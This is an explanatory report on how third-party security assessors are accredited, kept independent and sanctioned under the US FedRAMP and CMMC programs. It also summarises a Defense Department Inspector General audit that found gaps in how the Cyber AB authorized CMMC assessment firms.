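# Independence and quality of third-party security assessors in FedRAMP and CMMC

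## What are FedRAMP and CMMC assessors, and what do they do?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) are United States government programs that check how well private companies protect government information. FedRAMP covers cloud services that federal agencies use, while CMMC covers companies that work for the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). In both programs, private assessment firms do much of the checking, and the company being assessed hires and pays the firm.

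### What each program protects, and who decides

Steven VanRoekel, then the Federal Chief Information Officer, established FedRAMP in December 2011 with the memorandum *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*. Agencies had been reviewing cloud services separately and duplicating a lot of work. The memorandum called for a single set of security requirements and a shared store of finished reviews that any agency could use. Congress wrote the program into law in 2022 and placed it in the General Services Administration (GSA). The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the current memorandum, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, in 2024.

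A cloud company has to go through FedRAMP only if it wants federal customers. OMB's *M-24-15 Section IV. The FedRAMP Authorization Process* describes two routes to approval. On the agency route, a senior person at one agency, called an authorizing official, signs the approval and formally accepts the risk of using the service. On the program route, the FedRAMP Director signs. Every other agency that wants the service must still issue its own "authorization to operate", but by law it must presume that the existing security assessment is adequate. It can set that presumption aside if it has a demonstrable need for more security, or if it finds the existing material "wholly or substantially deficient". Many agencies can therefore rely on the same assessment, and a mistake in it can affect all of their decisions.

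CMMC protects two kinds of information on contractors' own systems. Federal contract information is non-public material that a company receives or produces under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive, and although it is not classified, rules require the government to safeguard it. The Department relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Most of the security requirements are older than CMMC. Since 2016, contractors have had to meet 15 requirements for contract information and 110 for CUI, but the Department largely took their word that they did. In 2019 its Inspector General found that companies did not apply the CUI requirements consistently, and the next year the Department created CMMC to verify that contractors were meeting the requirements as they had promised.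 In 2024 it simplified the program into three levels, which GAO set out as follows.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The contractor itself | Every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor itself or, where the CUI is defense-related, a private firm | Every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 and 24 more | The Defense Department's own inspectors | Every three years |

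Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The private firms that assess contractors at Level 2 are called CMMC third-party assessment organizations (C3PAOs). The government inspectors at Level 3 work for the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC).

Under the CMMC rule, published in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the Department's program manager for a purchase picks the required level, and a company without that status cannot win the contract. The rule also applies to subcontractors who handle the information, but it exempts purchases solely of off-the-shelf commercial products. At Level 2, the C3PAO issues the certificate itself. This requires more trust in the assessor than FedRAMP does, because a government official signs every FedRAMP approval.

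As of December 2026, FedRAMP is moving to its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which it released on June 24 and which will govern nearly all certifications from January 1, 2027. CMMC entered its first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessment, in November 2025. In July 2026, the Department suspended the second phase, which was to expand the use of C3PAO assessments.

### Why the government relies on private firms

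VanRoekel wanted the assessments to be consistent and independent. For agencies to reuse one another's reviews, someone outside both the vendor and the first agency had to conduct them the same way each time. The model came from what standards bodies call conformity assessment, in which a qualified outsider checks a product or organization against a published standard.

FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* now gives a more practical reason for using private firms: they let assessment capacity grow with industry's needs without FedRAMP having to run a complete assessment organization of its own. Cloud providers hire the firms, so providers rather than taxpayers pay for the initial assessment, and the assessed company is the assessor's customer.

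A 2022 statute made FedRAMP itself responsible for assessing cloud services and allowed it to use "an independent assessment service" to help, as FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains. FedRAMP adopted that phrase as the new name for the firms, which until June 2026 it had called third-party assessment organizations (3PAOs), the name in the 2011 memorandum. The firms still perform "the bulk" of the verification and validation, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Service Responsibilities*. A provider can have FedRAMP assess it directly only if the government has singled out its service as a priority, which FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) describes as "extremely rare".

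The argument for using private assessors in CMMC is the number of assessments required. One stated purpose of the program is to give the Department "a viable means" of conducting as many assessments as it needs. The private market may not be able to supply them all. In December 2025 there were 92 authorized C3PAOs and 633 certified individual assessors, and GAO criticized the Department for having no documented plan in case private capacity fell short.

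### A FedRAMP assessment, step by step

FedRAMP is replacing its traditional procedure, but agencies that sponsor a cloud service can still ask for it. Knowing the traditional procedure also makes the new one easier to understand.

The provider first writes a system security plan, which describes the service, the security requirements that apply to it and how the provider meets each one. Many providers hire consultants for this, sometimes from firms that also work as assessors. A firm that has advised on a service must wait two years before assessing it, according to FedRAMP's *Roles and Responsibilities*.

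The plan also defines the assessment boundary, which is the list of servers, software, connections and outside services that count as part of the system. Assessors test only what is inside the boundary, so a misplaced one can spoil an otherwise careful assessment. Providers sometimes leave out a component that the service needs to run, and the agency then has to decide explicitly whether to accept the risk.

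Next the assessor writes a test plan covering the scope, method, schedule and rules of engagement, with separate attachments for the penetration test and for any sampling (a large service may have thousands of near-identical machines, and the assessor inspects only a few). FedRAMP's *Security Assessment Plan (SAP)* advises the provider to check that the scope matches the boundary and to work with the assessor on adjustments. Both parties then sign the plan. Some of this is unavoidable, because nobody should attack a live system without agreed limits, but it means the company under test helps set the terms of the test and knows them in advance.

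Assessors use three methods in their fieldwork: examine, interview and test. These terms come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes the underlying security standards. If administrators are required to log in with a password and a second proof of identity, an assessor might examine the login settings, interview an administrator about exceptions, and then try to log in with the password alone. The assessor also checks the results of vulnerability scans, in which software searches the system for known flaws. Finally, in a penetration test, skilled people try to break in.

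The assessor puts the results in a security assessment report, along with a recommendation for or against approval. The provider responds with a plan of action and milestones, which lists the remaining weaknesses and a date for fixing each.

According to FedRAMP's *Authorization*, government review starts when the agency receives both documents, at least two weeks before a meeting where the assessor presents its findings and the provider presents its repairs. Agency staff look for contradictions, such as a diagram that does not match the written description. They can send the assessor back for more testing, for instance if it never checked whether federal data was encrypted. Once satisfied, the authorizing official signs. FedRAMP then reviews the package as "a final set of eyes" before listing the service for other agencies, although the same page describes the review team's first pass as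 "cursory".

Nearly all of this review consists of reading and asking questions. OMB allows expert "red team" exercises, in which specialists imitate a real attacker, at any point during or after the process, but they are not a fixed part of it. The officials who accept the risk usually rely on the vendor's and the assessor's accounts of the system.

FedRAMP's 2026 rules require assessors to examine a provider's technical measures directly, including the underlying code where appropriate, rather than rely only on documents and screenshots. The rules divide the work into verification (did the provider build what it documented?) and validation (does it work?). In FedRAMP's example of a firewall, assessors verify that the blocking rules are in place, then validate that they actually block traffic. FedRAMP also tells assessors to question the provider's engineers and then test their explanations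 independently.

FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* also removes the separate test plan and assessment report from the program route, and assessors no longer recommend for or against certification. They give their findings to the provider, who includes them in its own package for the government. The provider may reformat the findings but not change their meaning, and the assessor must check that the meaning is unchanged. FedRAMP also expects the assessor to join its review and explain any concerns directly, which matters more now that the provider holds the written record.

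Most providers need an assessment every year. For services under Rev5, the older of FedRAMP's two sets of security requirements, these assessments must cover a fixed list of controls each year and all controls within three years. The yearly list includes penetration testing at the lowest of the three regular classes and red team exercises at the two above it. FedRAMP will stop taking new agency-sponsored applications on June 11, 2027, so the traditional sequence will eventually end. The new rules are only months old, so it is too early to know how much they have changed assessors' work.

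### How a CMMC Level 2 assessment differs

A C3PAO assesses contractors against a shorter and more rigid list of 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171. A companion document breaks each requirement into objectives, and a contractor meets a requirement only if it meets every applicable objective.

The contractor arranges the assessment with a C3PAO, which first reads the contractor's security plan, confirms the scope and judges whether the company is ready. The assessment then begins with a joint briefing, and the team meets with the contractor daily to discuss progress and problems, as Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Updates Coming to the CMMC Level 2 Procedural Guide in December* (2025) describes. The team reports its results before the certificate is issued. A company that falls short on certain requirements can receive a conditional status, which expires unless the company fixes the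 gaps and a C3PAO confirms the fixes within 180 days.

The 110 requirements at Level 2 do not include penetration testing, so a C3PAO can certify a company that has never had a penetration test. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, including one that the contractor carry out a penetration test at least once a year.

The government's role is also different in CMMC. The C3PAO reviews the quality of its own assessment and uploads the results to a Defense Department database, with a finding for each objective and a list of the evidence files. The list includes a hash for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that an inspector can later tell whether anyone has changed it. The database automatically passes the results to the system that holds contractors' official status. The government scrutinizes the findings only afterwards, if at all. When the Department has reason to doubt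 a certificate, it can send DIBCAC to assess the company, and under the rule in the eCFR, DIBCAC's results override the C3PAO's.

A defense contractor under CMMC that keeps CUI in a commercial cloud must use a service that has FedRAMP approval at the Moderate level or above, or that meets equivalent requirements. So the security of defense information may depend on a FedRAMP assessor whom neither the contractor nor its C3PAO hired.

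### Who checks the assessors

Both programs answer this with accreditation, a formal finding that an assessment firm is competent and impartial under a published standard. It works as a chain. One standard governs the firm, an accreditation body judges the firm against it, and a second standard governs the accreditation body. The standards come from two international organizations, ISO and the IEC:

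- ISO/IEC 17020 sets requirements for organizations that carry out inspections, and so for the assessment firms.
- ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for the bodies that accredit such firms.
- ISO/IEC 17024 sets requirements for organizations that certify individual people, such as the assessors on a C3PAO's team.

The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) accredits FedRAMP assessment firms, and a firm needs this accreditation before FedRAMP will recognize it. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit that works under a no-cost contract with the Defense Department, accredits CMMC assessment firms. The eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* requires the Cyber AB to pass a peer assessment by accreditation bodies from an international network. A separate organization trains and certifies individual CMMC assessors. A subsidiary of the Cyber AB used to do this, but in December 2025 the Cyber AB announced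 the transfer of the role to ISACA, a professional association.

Accreditation is evidence that a firm is qualified, but only indirect evidence that its reports are sound. VanRoekel described the accreditation body's task as determining whether a firm has the skills, expertise and quality systems for the work. A firm can have all of these and still miss a serious flaw in a client's system.

In CMMC, firms may start work before the chain of accreditation is complete. An "authorized" C3PAO has met the program's other conditions but does not yet hold its ISO accreditation. It can issue certificates in the meantime, and has 27 months to meet ISO/IEC 17020. The Cyber AB has 24 months from the Department's approval to meet ISO/IEC 17011, and may authorize firms before it does. DIBCAC inspects each C3PAO's own computer systems before authorization. This checks whether the firm can keep its clients'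 information safe, but a firm could pass and still be poor at assessing other organizations' security.

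## How does a firm become a FedRAMP assessor, and how can it lose that status?

Before a firm can assess cloud services for FedRAMP, A2LA must accredit it and FedRAMP must recognize it. FedRAMP may not accept assessments from anyone else. FedRAMP (2026) sets out the conditions in its recognition rules, the part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026 that covers assessors' status. These rules took effect on July 4, 2026. Most restate older requirements, and FedRAMP considers only one change significant, a minimum number of assessments.

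### From application to recognition

A firm first seeks accreditation through A2LA's Cybersecurity Inspection Body Program, which covers many kinds of security assessment, including checks against NIST SP 800-171 (the standard behind CMMC Level 2) and the payment-card industry's rules. A2LA judges the firm against ISO/IEC 17020 and its own supplement, R335. The firm must hold this accreditation for at least a year before it can become a FedRAMP assessor.

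During that year the firm has to show A2LA that it is competent and run a quality management system, a set of written procedures meant to make every assessment consistent. FedRAMP's *300-0*, a training course for assessors that predates the 2026 rules, describes the remaining steps. The firm petitions A2LA, which may recommend it to FedRAMP. FedRAMP can ask for more evidence before it approves or rejects the recommendation. An approved firm attends a kickoff meeting, and its staff attest in writing that they know FedRAMP and the federal information security law. Assessors also have to take eight FedRAMP training courses, the first of which ends in a quiz with a pass mark of 80%.

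BCR Cyber (formerly Baltimore Cyber Range) also runs a practical test. According to A2LA, a team gets four hours with a simulated cloud system. It reads a shortened security plan and then looks for faults in 20 security controls, using the same methods as in a real assessment. BCR Cyber presumably knows which controls are faulty, so it can compare the team's conclusions with the right answers. This is the most direct check on the route to recognition, but it is a short exercise on a small system and doesn't involve a paying client.

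### Independence from clients and owners

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into three types. Combining the descriptions in the FedRAMP course with those of Cenosco, a software vendor, gives these definitions:

- A Type A body is an independent third party that inspects for outside clients.
- A Type B body is a separate unit of a larger organization and inspects for that organization.
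- A Type C body also belongs to a larger organization, but it can serve outside clients and need not be a separate unit. It must have safeguards that keep inspection apart from the organization's other work.

FedRAMP admits Types A and C, and requires both to be independent of any cloud provider they assess. It excludes Type B, which keeps out a provider's in-house inspectors. Because Type C is allowed, a large auditing company can assess cloud services while its other departments sell other products or services. Most FedRAMP assessors are Type A, according to the course.

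In March, ISO (2026) published a new edition of the standard that reduces these categories to two, "Type A" and "Type non-A". Accredited firms have three years to move to it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a guide from the British accreditation body UKAS. A2LA already lists both editions among its requirements for FedRAMP assessors. Since the new edition no longer separates Type B from Type C, FedRAMP and A2LA will have to find another way to specify which "non-A" firms they admit.

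The two-year bar on assessors that have advised a provider covers only "the same cloud service offering", so a firm can advise one client while it assesses another. It could also advise a provider on one product and assess a different product for the same provider, collecting both fees. Two assessors could trade clients, each advising the companies that the other assesses, without breaking the rule as written. An earlier preview of FedRAMP's guidance, from May 2026, was broader. It required a firm that helped a provider prepare for an assessment to leave that assessment to someone else, and it mentioned no time limit. A2LA may still object to some of these arrangements, because ISO/IEC 17020 sets its own impartiality requirements.

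The recognition rules also do not specify how much advice would count as consulting and trigger the two-year bar. Assessors may give general advice during an assessment if it does not improperly influence the process. They may not, for example, tell a provider that a particular design will pass, but they may discuss better testing methods and offer advice that improves security.

R311, A2LA's supplement for FedRAMP assessors, addresses another possible conflict of interest, which arises when a firm uses its own software in an assessment. The firm must document why this does not compromise its impartiality toward the client, and A2LA and FedRAMP review the explanation. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported this requirement as part of a revision that A2LA phased in by January 2022.

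Foreign ownership matters because an assessor learns in detail the weaknesses of a system that holds government data. Section 3612 of the FedRAMP Authorization Act, the program's 2022 statute, requires each assessor to report every year on any foreign interest, influence or control. The assessor must also notify GSA within 48 hours of a change in foreign ownership or control, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). A2LA announced in September 2023 that it would collect the declarations on a FedRAMP form as part of its annual assessment of each firm.

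The 2026 rules keep both deadlines and require FedRAMP to maintain a process for collecting the declarations. The recognition rules do not cap foreign ownership or specify how FedRAMP should respond to a worrying declaration.

### Who must be on the team

R311 also sets the makeup of the assessment team, which is normally a senior assessor, a junior assessor and a penetration tester. Two people are enough for a readiness review (a preliminary check before the full assessment) and for assessments of some low-impact software services.

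The senior assessor has most of the responsibility. FedRAMP's 2023 standards required this person to have at least five years of auditing or assessment experience, the CISSP (a general security credential) and one other industry certification.

FedRAMP later proposed changes to R311 after a meeting with assessors in the 2024 fiscal year. FedRAMP complained that it kept receiving poor documentation and inaccurate or incomplete testing, which forced firms to resubmit their work. The assessors complained about the cost of training junior staff. The proposal gave something to each side:

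- Senior assessors could hold any of 13 main credentials instead of the CISSP specifically, plus a second certification.
- Junior assessors would need no certification, but would work under a senior assessor.
- Required training would fall from 32 hours a year to 24, with more of the content set by FedRAMP.
- Penetration testers would need two years of experience and one certification, and would have to pass an individual practical exam.

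Until then, according to the proposal, only senior and junior assessors had to take the BCR Cyber exercise, so penetration testers had no practical exam of their own. The proposed exam would combine multiple-choice questions with a live test in which testers find faults on a network of several servers and match them to the right security controls. This part of the proposal was the most likely to improve assessments, while most of the rest would make staffing cheaper or more flexible.

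The 2026 rules require firms to follow the latest version of R311 rather than listing qualifications themselves. They also make any work by unqualified staff invalid for FedRAMP purposes, even if the findings are correct. Under the 2023 standards, qualified people had to redo such work.

### Staying recognized

A2LA checks every recognized firm each year (a "surveillance assessment") and fully reassesses it at least once every two years. The firm must pass both. If A2LA finds that the firm falls short of a requirement (a "nonconformity"), the firm has 75 days to correct it. After that, A2LA reports to FedRAMP, which marks the firm "In Remediation" on its public Marketplace and requires a corrective action plan. A firm whose accreditation lapses loses its recognition immediately.

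The most significant new rule, titled "Actually Do Assessments", requires a firm to complete at least two assessments every two years for services in Classes B, C or D, FedRAMP's three regular classes. Both initial and ongoing assessments count. FedRAMP (2026) explained in a public notice, NTC-0005, that some companies had sought recognition with no intention of assessing anyone. A few admitted in public comments that they had paid a considerable amount for A2LA accreditation solely to sell advice. FedRAMP replied that accreditation does not test a company's ability to advise, so recognition was misleading these companies' customers. Its own training course, however, had described it as "fine and acceptable" for recognized firms to consult instead of assess, provided they did not then assess the same system.

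FedRAMP first proposed a minimum of three assessments and reduced it to two after public comment. In the same notice, it dropped a plan to publish assessors' prices. FedRAMP will warn a firm that is within six months of losing recognition and ask for a corrective action plan. In NTC-0005, it promised leniency for delays outside the firm's control. For firms already recognized, the two-year period began on June 1, 2026, so none of them can lose recognition under this rule before mid-2028.

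Firms' experience varies widely. Schellman (2026), an assessment firm, says in its own press release that it has assessed more than 200 cloud services for FedRAMP. FedRAMP's Marketplace entry *Securisea, Inc* shows four assessments for a firm recognized since April 2020. Another entry, FedRAMP's *Insight Assurance*, shows none for a firm accredited in September 2025, although a newcomer may not have finished its first. A large number of assessments does not prove that they were good. Still, a provider choosing from the Marketplace could hire a firm with hundreds of FedRAMP assessments or one with none, and both would have the same recognition.

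The minimum will remove firms that never assess anyone, but a firm could meet it with two bad assessments. Under an older version of R311, a firm that completed no assessment in a year had to send a team through the BCR Cyber exercise again, which at least tested whether its people could still do the work.

### Do the rules test procedures or findings?

The 2026 rules contain seven performance standards for assessors' work. The training course listed six, so the two sets are easy to compare.

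| Standard in 2026 | In the earlier six? | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Complete documents on first submission | Yes | Procedure |
| Clear, complete, concise and consistent content | Yes | Quality of the writing |
| Correct format | As part of document quality | Procedure |
| Timeliness and responsiveness | Yes | Procedure |
| Accurate and complete testing | Yes | Findings |
| Freedom from the provider's influence | Yes | Conduct, and so indirectly findings |
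| Chain of custody for documents and evidence | No, though already a duty | Procedure |

Chain of custody means keeping control of the evidence and the assessor's documents, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. The earlier list also included staff qualifications, which a separate rule now covers.

Only the standard on accurate testing deals directly with whether the assessor was right. The others can help indirectly, since an assessor who gives in to a client's demands will probably report fewer problems, and a contradictory report may be a sign of careless testing. But a firm could meet all the procedural standards with a punctual, well-written report that misses an obvious security flaw.

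The standard on accuracy is also the hardest to enforce. A reviewer can see from the documents that a test is missing or that two results conflict, but usually has to check the system itself to discover that an assessor wrongly passed something it tested. The recognition rules do not require FedRAMP or A2LA to repeat a sample of each firm's tests, and they set no acceptable error rate. They also do not require a review of the assessor when an attacker later breaks into a service it assessed.

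FedRAMP's guide for cloud providers, *Finding an Assessor*, acknowledges these limits. It describes recognition as a "minimum bar" focused on administrative capabilities and basic requirements. It adds that neither FedRAMP nor A2LA reviews expertise "in significant depth", and warns that technical skill will "vary widely". The guide originally said that a Marketplace listing "does represent an endorsement" of a business. A reader pointed out that this was the opposite of the intended meaning, and FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records the correction in September.

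Providers can act on this warning by interviewing several firms and checking their references, as the guide recommends. A federal agency that relies on the finished assessment usually lacks that opportunity because it had no part in choosing the assessor.

### How a firm loses its status

The training course describes three levels of sanction. For minor problems, such as incomplete testing or a poor report, FedRAMP calls the firm to a consultation. The firm then has ten business days to submit an internal corrective action plan, which must explain what went wrong, why, and how and when the firm will fix it. FedRAMP's director has to approve the plan, and A2LA sees it at the firm's next assessment.

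Repeated problems, or failure to carry out that plan, lead to remediation. FedRAMP sends a formal letter to the firm, the affected client, and the agency official responsible for the approval, if there is one. The firm again has ten business days to produce a plan. Until the director approves it, FedRAMP accepts no new work from the firm for any client. This puts commercial pressure on the firm, but it can also delay cloud providers that did nothing wrong.

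FedRAMP revokes a firm's recognition for severe deficiencies or for failing to complete the formal plan. The firm is removed from the Marketplace and can no longer perform FedRAMP assessments. To return, it must go back to A2LA's entry program and perform successfully there for a year. After a second revocation, FedRAMP may never recognize it again.

The 2026 recognition rules keep consultation meetings, corrective action plans, revocation and the permanent exclusion. They do not repeat the ten-day deadlines or define which failures are minor and which severe, so FedRAMP has considerable discretion.

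FedRAMP does use some of these powers. For example, it imposed a corrective action plan on one assessor, Kratos. FedRAMP's public log of website changes has no entries from January 2025 to mid-November 2026 about an assessor entering remediation or losing recognition (FedRAMP, 2026). That is weak evidence that none did, because the log mostly covers new rules, notices and site features. The Marketplace also gives little evidence of past cases, because it shows the remediation label only during remediation and no longer lists firms that have lost recognition.

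## How are CMMC assessors authorized, and what did the Pentagon's Inspector General find?

Three organizations vet a firm before it may certify defense contractors under CMMC. The Cyber AB runs the process and grants the authorization. The CMMC program office, which works under the Defense Department's Chief Information Officer (CIO), runs a background check, and DIBCAC inspects the firm's own computer systems. The Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), an internal watchdog, audited this process. Its *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) found that the Cyber AB had authorized firms without properly checking that they met some of the requirements, and that the Department had no procedure for catching this.

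### The twelve requirements

DoD OIG counted twelve requirements for authorization, and the Cyber AB is responsible for ten of them. The firm submits an application, pays one fee to apply and another on activation, and gives an interview about its business and readiness. It shows proof of insurance and signs an agreement and a code of professional conduct. It also needs an appeals process that the Cyber AB approves, and it must employ or contract with a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, who oversees the assessment teams' work. It must also pass a financial check and a review of its foreign ties.

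For the financial check, the Cyber AB obtains a business credit report and looks at the firm's debts, stability and legal filings. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reviews foreign ownership, control and influence, and the program office then decides whether the firm is eligible. An authorized firm must report any change within 15 business days. It loses its status if the change disqualifies it, a consequence that FedRAMP's recognition rules don't specify.

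The program office's own background check covers individuals connected with the firm. An outside company runs this automated check, using artificial intelligence to search watchlists, news reports and other sources for links to foreign adversaries, financial crime or fraud. The auditors found no fault with either background check.

DIBCAC then gives the firm the same Level 2 assessment it hopes to give others. To pass, the firm must meet all 110 requirements. In December 2022, DIBCAC found that one candidate had not adequately implemented 23 of them and had never done the risk assessments that one of the 23 depends on. The Cyber AB must pass the same assessment every three years. In an August 2026 letter to the Department about reforming CMMC, the Cyber AB (2026) reported that it had passed with the help of an outside security provider and a paid practice assessment.

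The Cyber AB's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization* gives the current fees as $6,000 to apply and $15,000 for authorization. It also requires assessment organizations to carry at least $1 million of coverage under each of three insurance policies and to undergo a new DIBCAC assessment every three years. The whole process takes about four to six months, according to the Cyber AB's *Assessing and Certification*.

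None of the twelve requirements involves a trial assessment. FedRAMP candidates have to find faults planted in a simulated cloud system, but a C3PAO can be authorized without showing that its team can find faults. The main evidence of the team's skill is its assessors' individual certifications.

### Who certifies the individual assessors

A CMMC Certified Assessor needs three years of experience in cybersecurity, one year in assessment or auditing, and a recognized industry credential. Candidates first earn a junior certification, then take another course, pass an exam, and undergo a federal background investigation. Someone with only the junior certification can join an assessment team but cannot make final decisions.

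ISACA, a professional association, has announced that it now manages the training, exams and certification, which it took over from the Cyber AB's subsidiary. The Department's 2020 contract had required the accreditation body only to put its assessor and training programs into separate business units, Inside Cybersecurity reported. While one organization handled both certification and authorization, the Cyber AB had a reason to want many people to pass the exams, because it could not authorize firms without certified staff.

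The rule requires the certifying organization to assign training, testing and certification to different people. An accreditor from outside the Cyber AB must also certify the exams, according to the eCFR.

### Rules on conflicts of interest and quality

The CMMC rule (32 CFR part 170) continues to bind firms after authorization. Section 170.8 requires the Cyber AB to write policies on conflicts of interest, professional conduct and ethics, which the program office must approve before they take effect. The policies cover the Cyber AB's people as well as the firms, assessors and trainers.

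CMMC restricts consulting more strictly than FedRAMP does. Nobody may help assess an organization that they helped prepare for any CMMC assessment in the previous three years. FedRAMP's two-year bar covers only the same cloud service, whereas a C3PAO cannot advise a contractor on one system and then certify a different one. Two C3PAOs could still advise each other's clients, and the three-year bar covers only advice given before the assessment. A firm that assesses a contractor leniently in the hope of selling it services afterward is instead subject to a general duty to avoid actual or perceived conflicts, which is much harder to apply.

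Employees, directors and committee members of the Cyber AB must disclose their conflicts of interest to the program office, and are barred from working in CMMC for a year after they leave. C3PAOs disclose their conflicts to the Cyber AB, which must investigate possible violations of the conduct code. The Cyber AB must tell the Department about a new investigation within 72 hours and report the outcome within 15 business days of finishing. The rule does not require anyone to publish these outcomes, so a contractor choosing a C3PAO may not learn of its past violations.

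eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* sets out the firms' own duties. Each assessment needs a team of at least two certified assessors, one of them qualified to lead. A third certified assessor, who may not be on the team, reviews its work before the firm uploads the results. This reviewer must examine every assessment and observe how the team conducts itself. The firm keeps its records for six years, including a list of the organizations it has advised, which would help an investigator enforce the three-year bar.

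The reviewer is independent of the team but not of the firm, which has an interest in finishing the job and keeping the client. The reviewer also manages appeals, so in a small C3PAO with only one reviewer, a contractor's appeal may go first to someone who has already approved the disputed finding. Either the contractor or the C3PAO can then take the appeal to the Cyber AB for a final decision.

Appeals also do more to catch mistaken failures than mistaken passes, because a contractor that passes by mistake has no reason to appeal. The Department depends on other sources to catch those passes. eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities* allows the program office to act on reports from anyone who knows a contractor's security practices, and to investigate or send in DIBCAC.

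In its August 2026 letter, the Cyber AB proposed reducing the staffing for assessments of small, well-organized contractors to a lead assessor and one reviewer. This would lower the price, but one person would make all the findings, and the reviewer would be the only colleague who could question them.

### How the Cyber AB is funded

The Department does not pay the Cyber AB. Their contract, which the Department of Defense (2020) signed in November 2020, lists the accreditation body's services at $0.00. According to the Cyber AB's *About Us*, the organization receives no taxpayer money and is funded mainly by application and renewal fees from participants in CMMC and in a second security program, which it joined in January 2025. Its directors are unpaid.

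The organization's tax filings, which ProPublica publishes in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Accreditation Body I*, show revenue of $5.06 million in 2024. About 95% came from its programs and the rest from investments. It had a surplus of about $805,000 that year, after losses of about $739,000 in 2022 and $78,000 in 2023. The chief executive, Matthew Travis, earned $347,595.

Firms' entry fees probably make up a minor part of the $19.4 million that the Cyber AB's programs brought in from 2020 to 2024. At today's prices, 110 firms (roughly the number in August 2026) would have paid about $2.3 million in total to apply and be authorized. The rest presumably came from renewals, unsuccessful applicants, and individuals seeking certification, though ProPublica's summary does not break it down.

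The Cyber AB still has a financial reason to admit firms and keep them, because a firm pays the authorization fee only if it is authorized and has reason to renew only if it keeps its status. A2LA has a similar incentive, since FedRAMP assessors pay for its accreditation. But the CMMC rule allows only one accreditation body at a time, so a firm cannot choose a more lenient one. This also leaves the Department with no alternative ready if the Cyber AB does its job badly.

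The rule's main safeguard is government supervision. The Cyber AB must show the program office all of its plans for raising revenue. The program office must monitor the Cyber AB's performance, and may review its decisions and look into alleged conflicts of interest. The audit tested how much of this supervision was taking place.

### What the auditors found

The auditors worked from September 2023 to September 2024. They reviewed the application files of 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized when the audit began. They chose the 11 with random numbers from a spreadsheet but treated the sample as "nonstatistical", so the results do not give a failure rate for all 48.

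The audit covered how firms became authorized and did not examine any firm's assessment of a contractor. Official assessments under the present version of CMMC had not yet begun when the program office told the auditors in November 2024 that every C3PAO would need reauthorization before starting them. DoD OIG warned that unqualified assessors could let contractors win work without adequate security. It also mentioned attacks on two Navy contractors in 2023 but did not connect either attack to a C3PAO.

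For the 11 firms, the auditors accepted that ten of the twelve requirements had been met. The problems concerned signed documents and staff.

The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file for two of the 11 firms. Its chief executive said the documents might have been lost when it moved to a new computer system in June 2022. It had since shut down the old system, so nobody could check. The auditors said that without signatures, the Cyber AB could not be sure the firms knew their obligations and could not revoke their authorization for breaking them. This matters less now that the federal rule requires C3PAOs to follow the conduct policies.

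For four of the 11, the Cyber AB had not verified that the quality control lead, who reviews every assessment, was certified. The chief executive said the organization had not strictly enforced this requirement because it did not think the leads needed technical skills. The program office disagreed and said it had told the Cyber AB so, but only verbally. The four leads may have been competent, but the two organizations responsible for admitting assessors had not settled in writing what a lead needed to know.

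The Cyber AB did not have adequate proof of staffing for any of the 11 firms. For the four assessors and one quality lead who worked under contract, it read the contracts, and this satisfied the auditors. The other seven assessors and ten quality leads were supposedly employees, but the Cyber AB asked them only for a business email address and accepted them as employees if it matched the format of the firm's other addresses.

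An email address is poor evidence of employment, because a company may keep an account open after someone leaves. It also doesn't show what the person's job is. Since this was the Cyber AB's standard way of checking employees, the problem probably affected many of the other 37 firms.

The auditors also criticized how firms were monitored after authorization. Firms had to pass a new DIBCAC assessment every three years, but the process did not include rechecking the other requirements. In the meantime, a firm could run into financial trouble, come under foreign ownership or lose its certified staff, and the agreements gave firms no guidance on reporting such changes.

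### The dispute over inactive accounts

The auditors also wanted to see how well DIBCAC inspected candidates. They planned to watch all four assessments scheduled for January to March 2024, but DIBCAC judged one firm not ready because it had misunderstood the requirements. The auditors accompanied the inspectors on the other three, read the same documents and sat in on the interviews.

They agreed with DIBCAC on 328 of 330 judgments. Both disagreements concerned a requirement to disable accounts after a defined period of inactivity, which is meant to stop intruders from using forgotten, unmonitored accounts. The auditors held that the requirement covers both individual accounts and group accounts, which several people use with the same password.

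One of the candidates had only two employees. Its administrators regularly looked for unused accounts and disabled them, but the company had not set a period of inactivity after which an account had to be disabled. DIBCAC passed it, reasoning that such a small company met the intent of the requirement and would probably never need to disable either employee's account. The auditors replied that the requirement applies to companies of any size and that this one could hire more people at any time.

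The other candidate disabled individual accounts after 90 days without use but had no procedure for group accounts. DIBCAC's team chief said the inspectors had always considered group accounts prohibited. The auditors found no such prohibition in the NIST standard or the Department's guidance. They thought both companies should have failed the whole assessment.

DIBCAC's parent agency, the Defense Contract Management Agency, conceded the case of the two-person company but disputed the other one for a new reason. That candidate used Google Cloud, which the agency said has no built-in group accounts. Google's "groups" are collections of individual accounts. People could share a password, but this would break Google's terms of service, and neither the inspectors nor the auditors had seen anyone do it.

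The new argument is better than the original because, if the company had no group accounts, its missing procedure left nothing unprotected. But terms of service can't stop two employees from sharing a login. DoD OIG noted that it had not heard this explanation during the audit and had received no supporting documents, so it kept its finding and asked for a copy of the terms.

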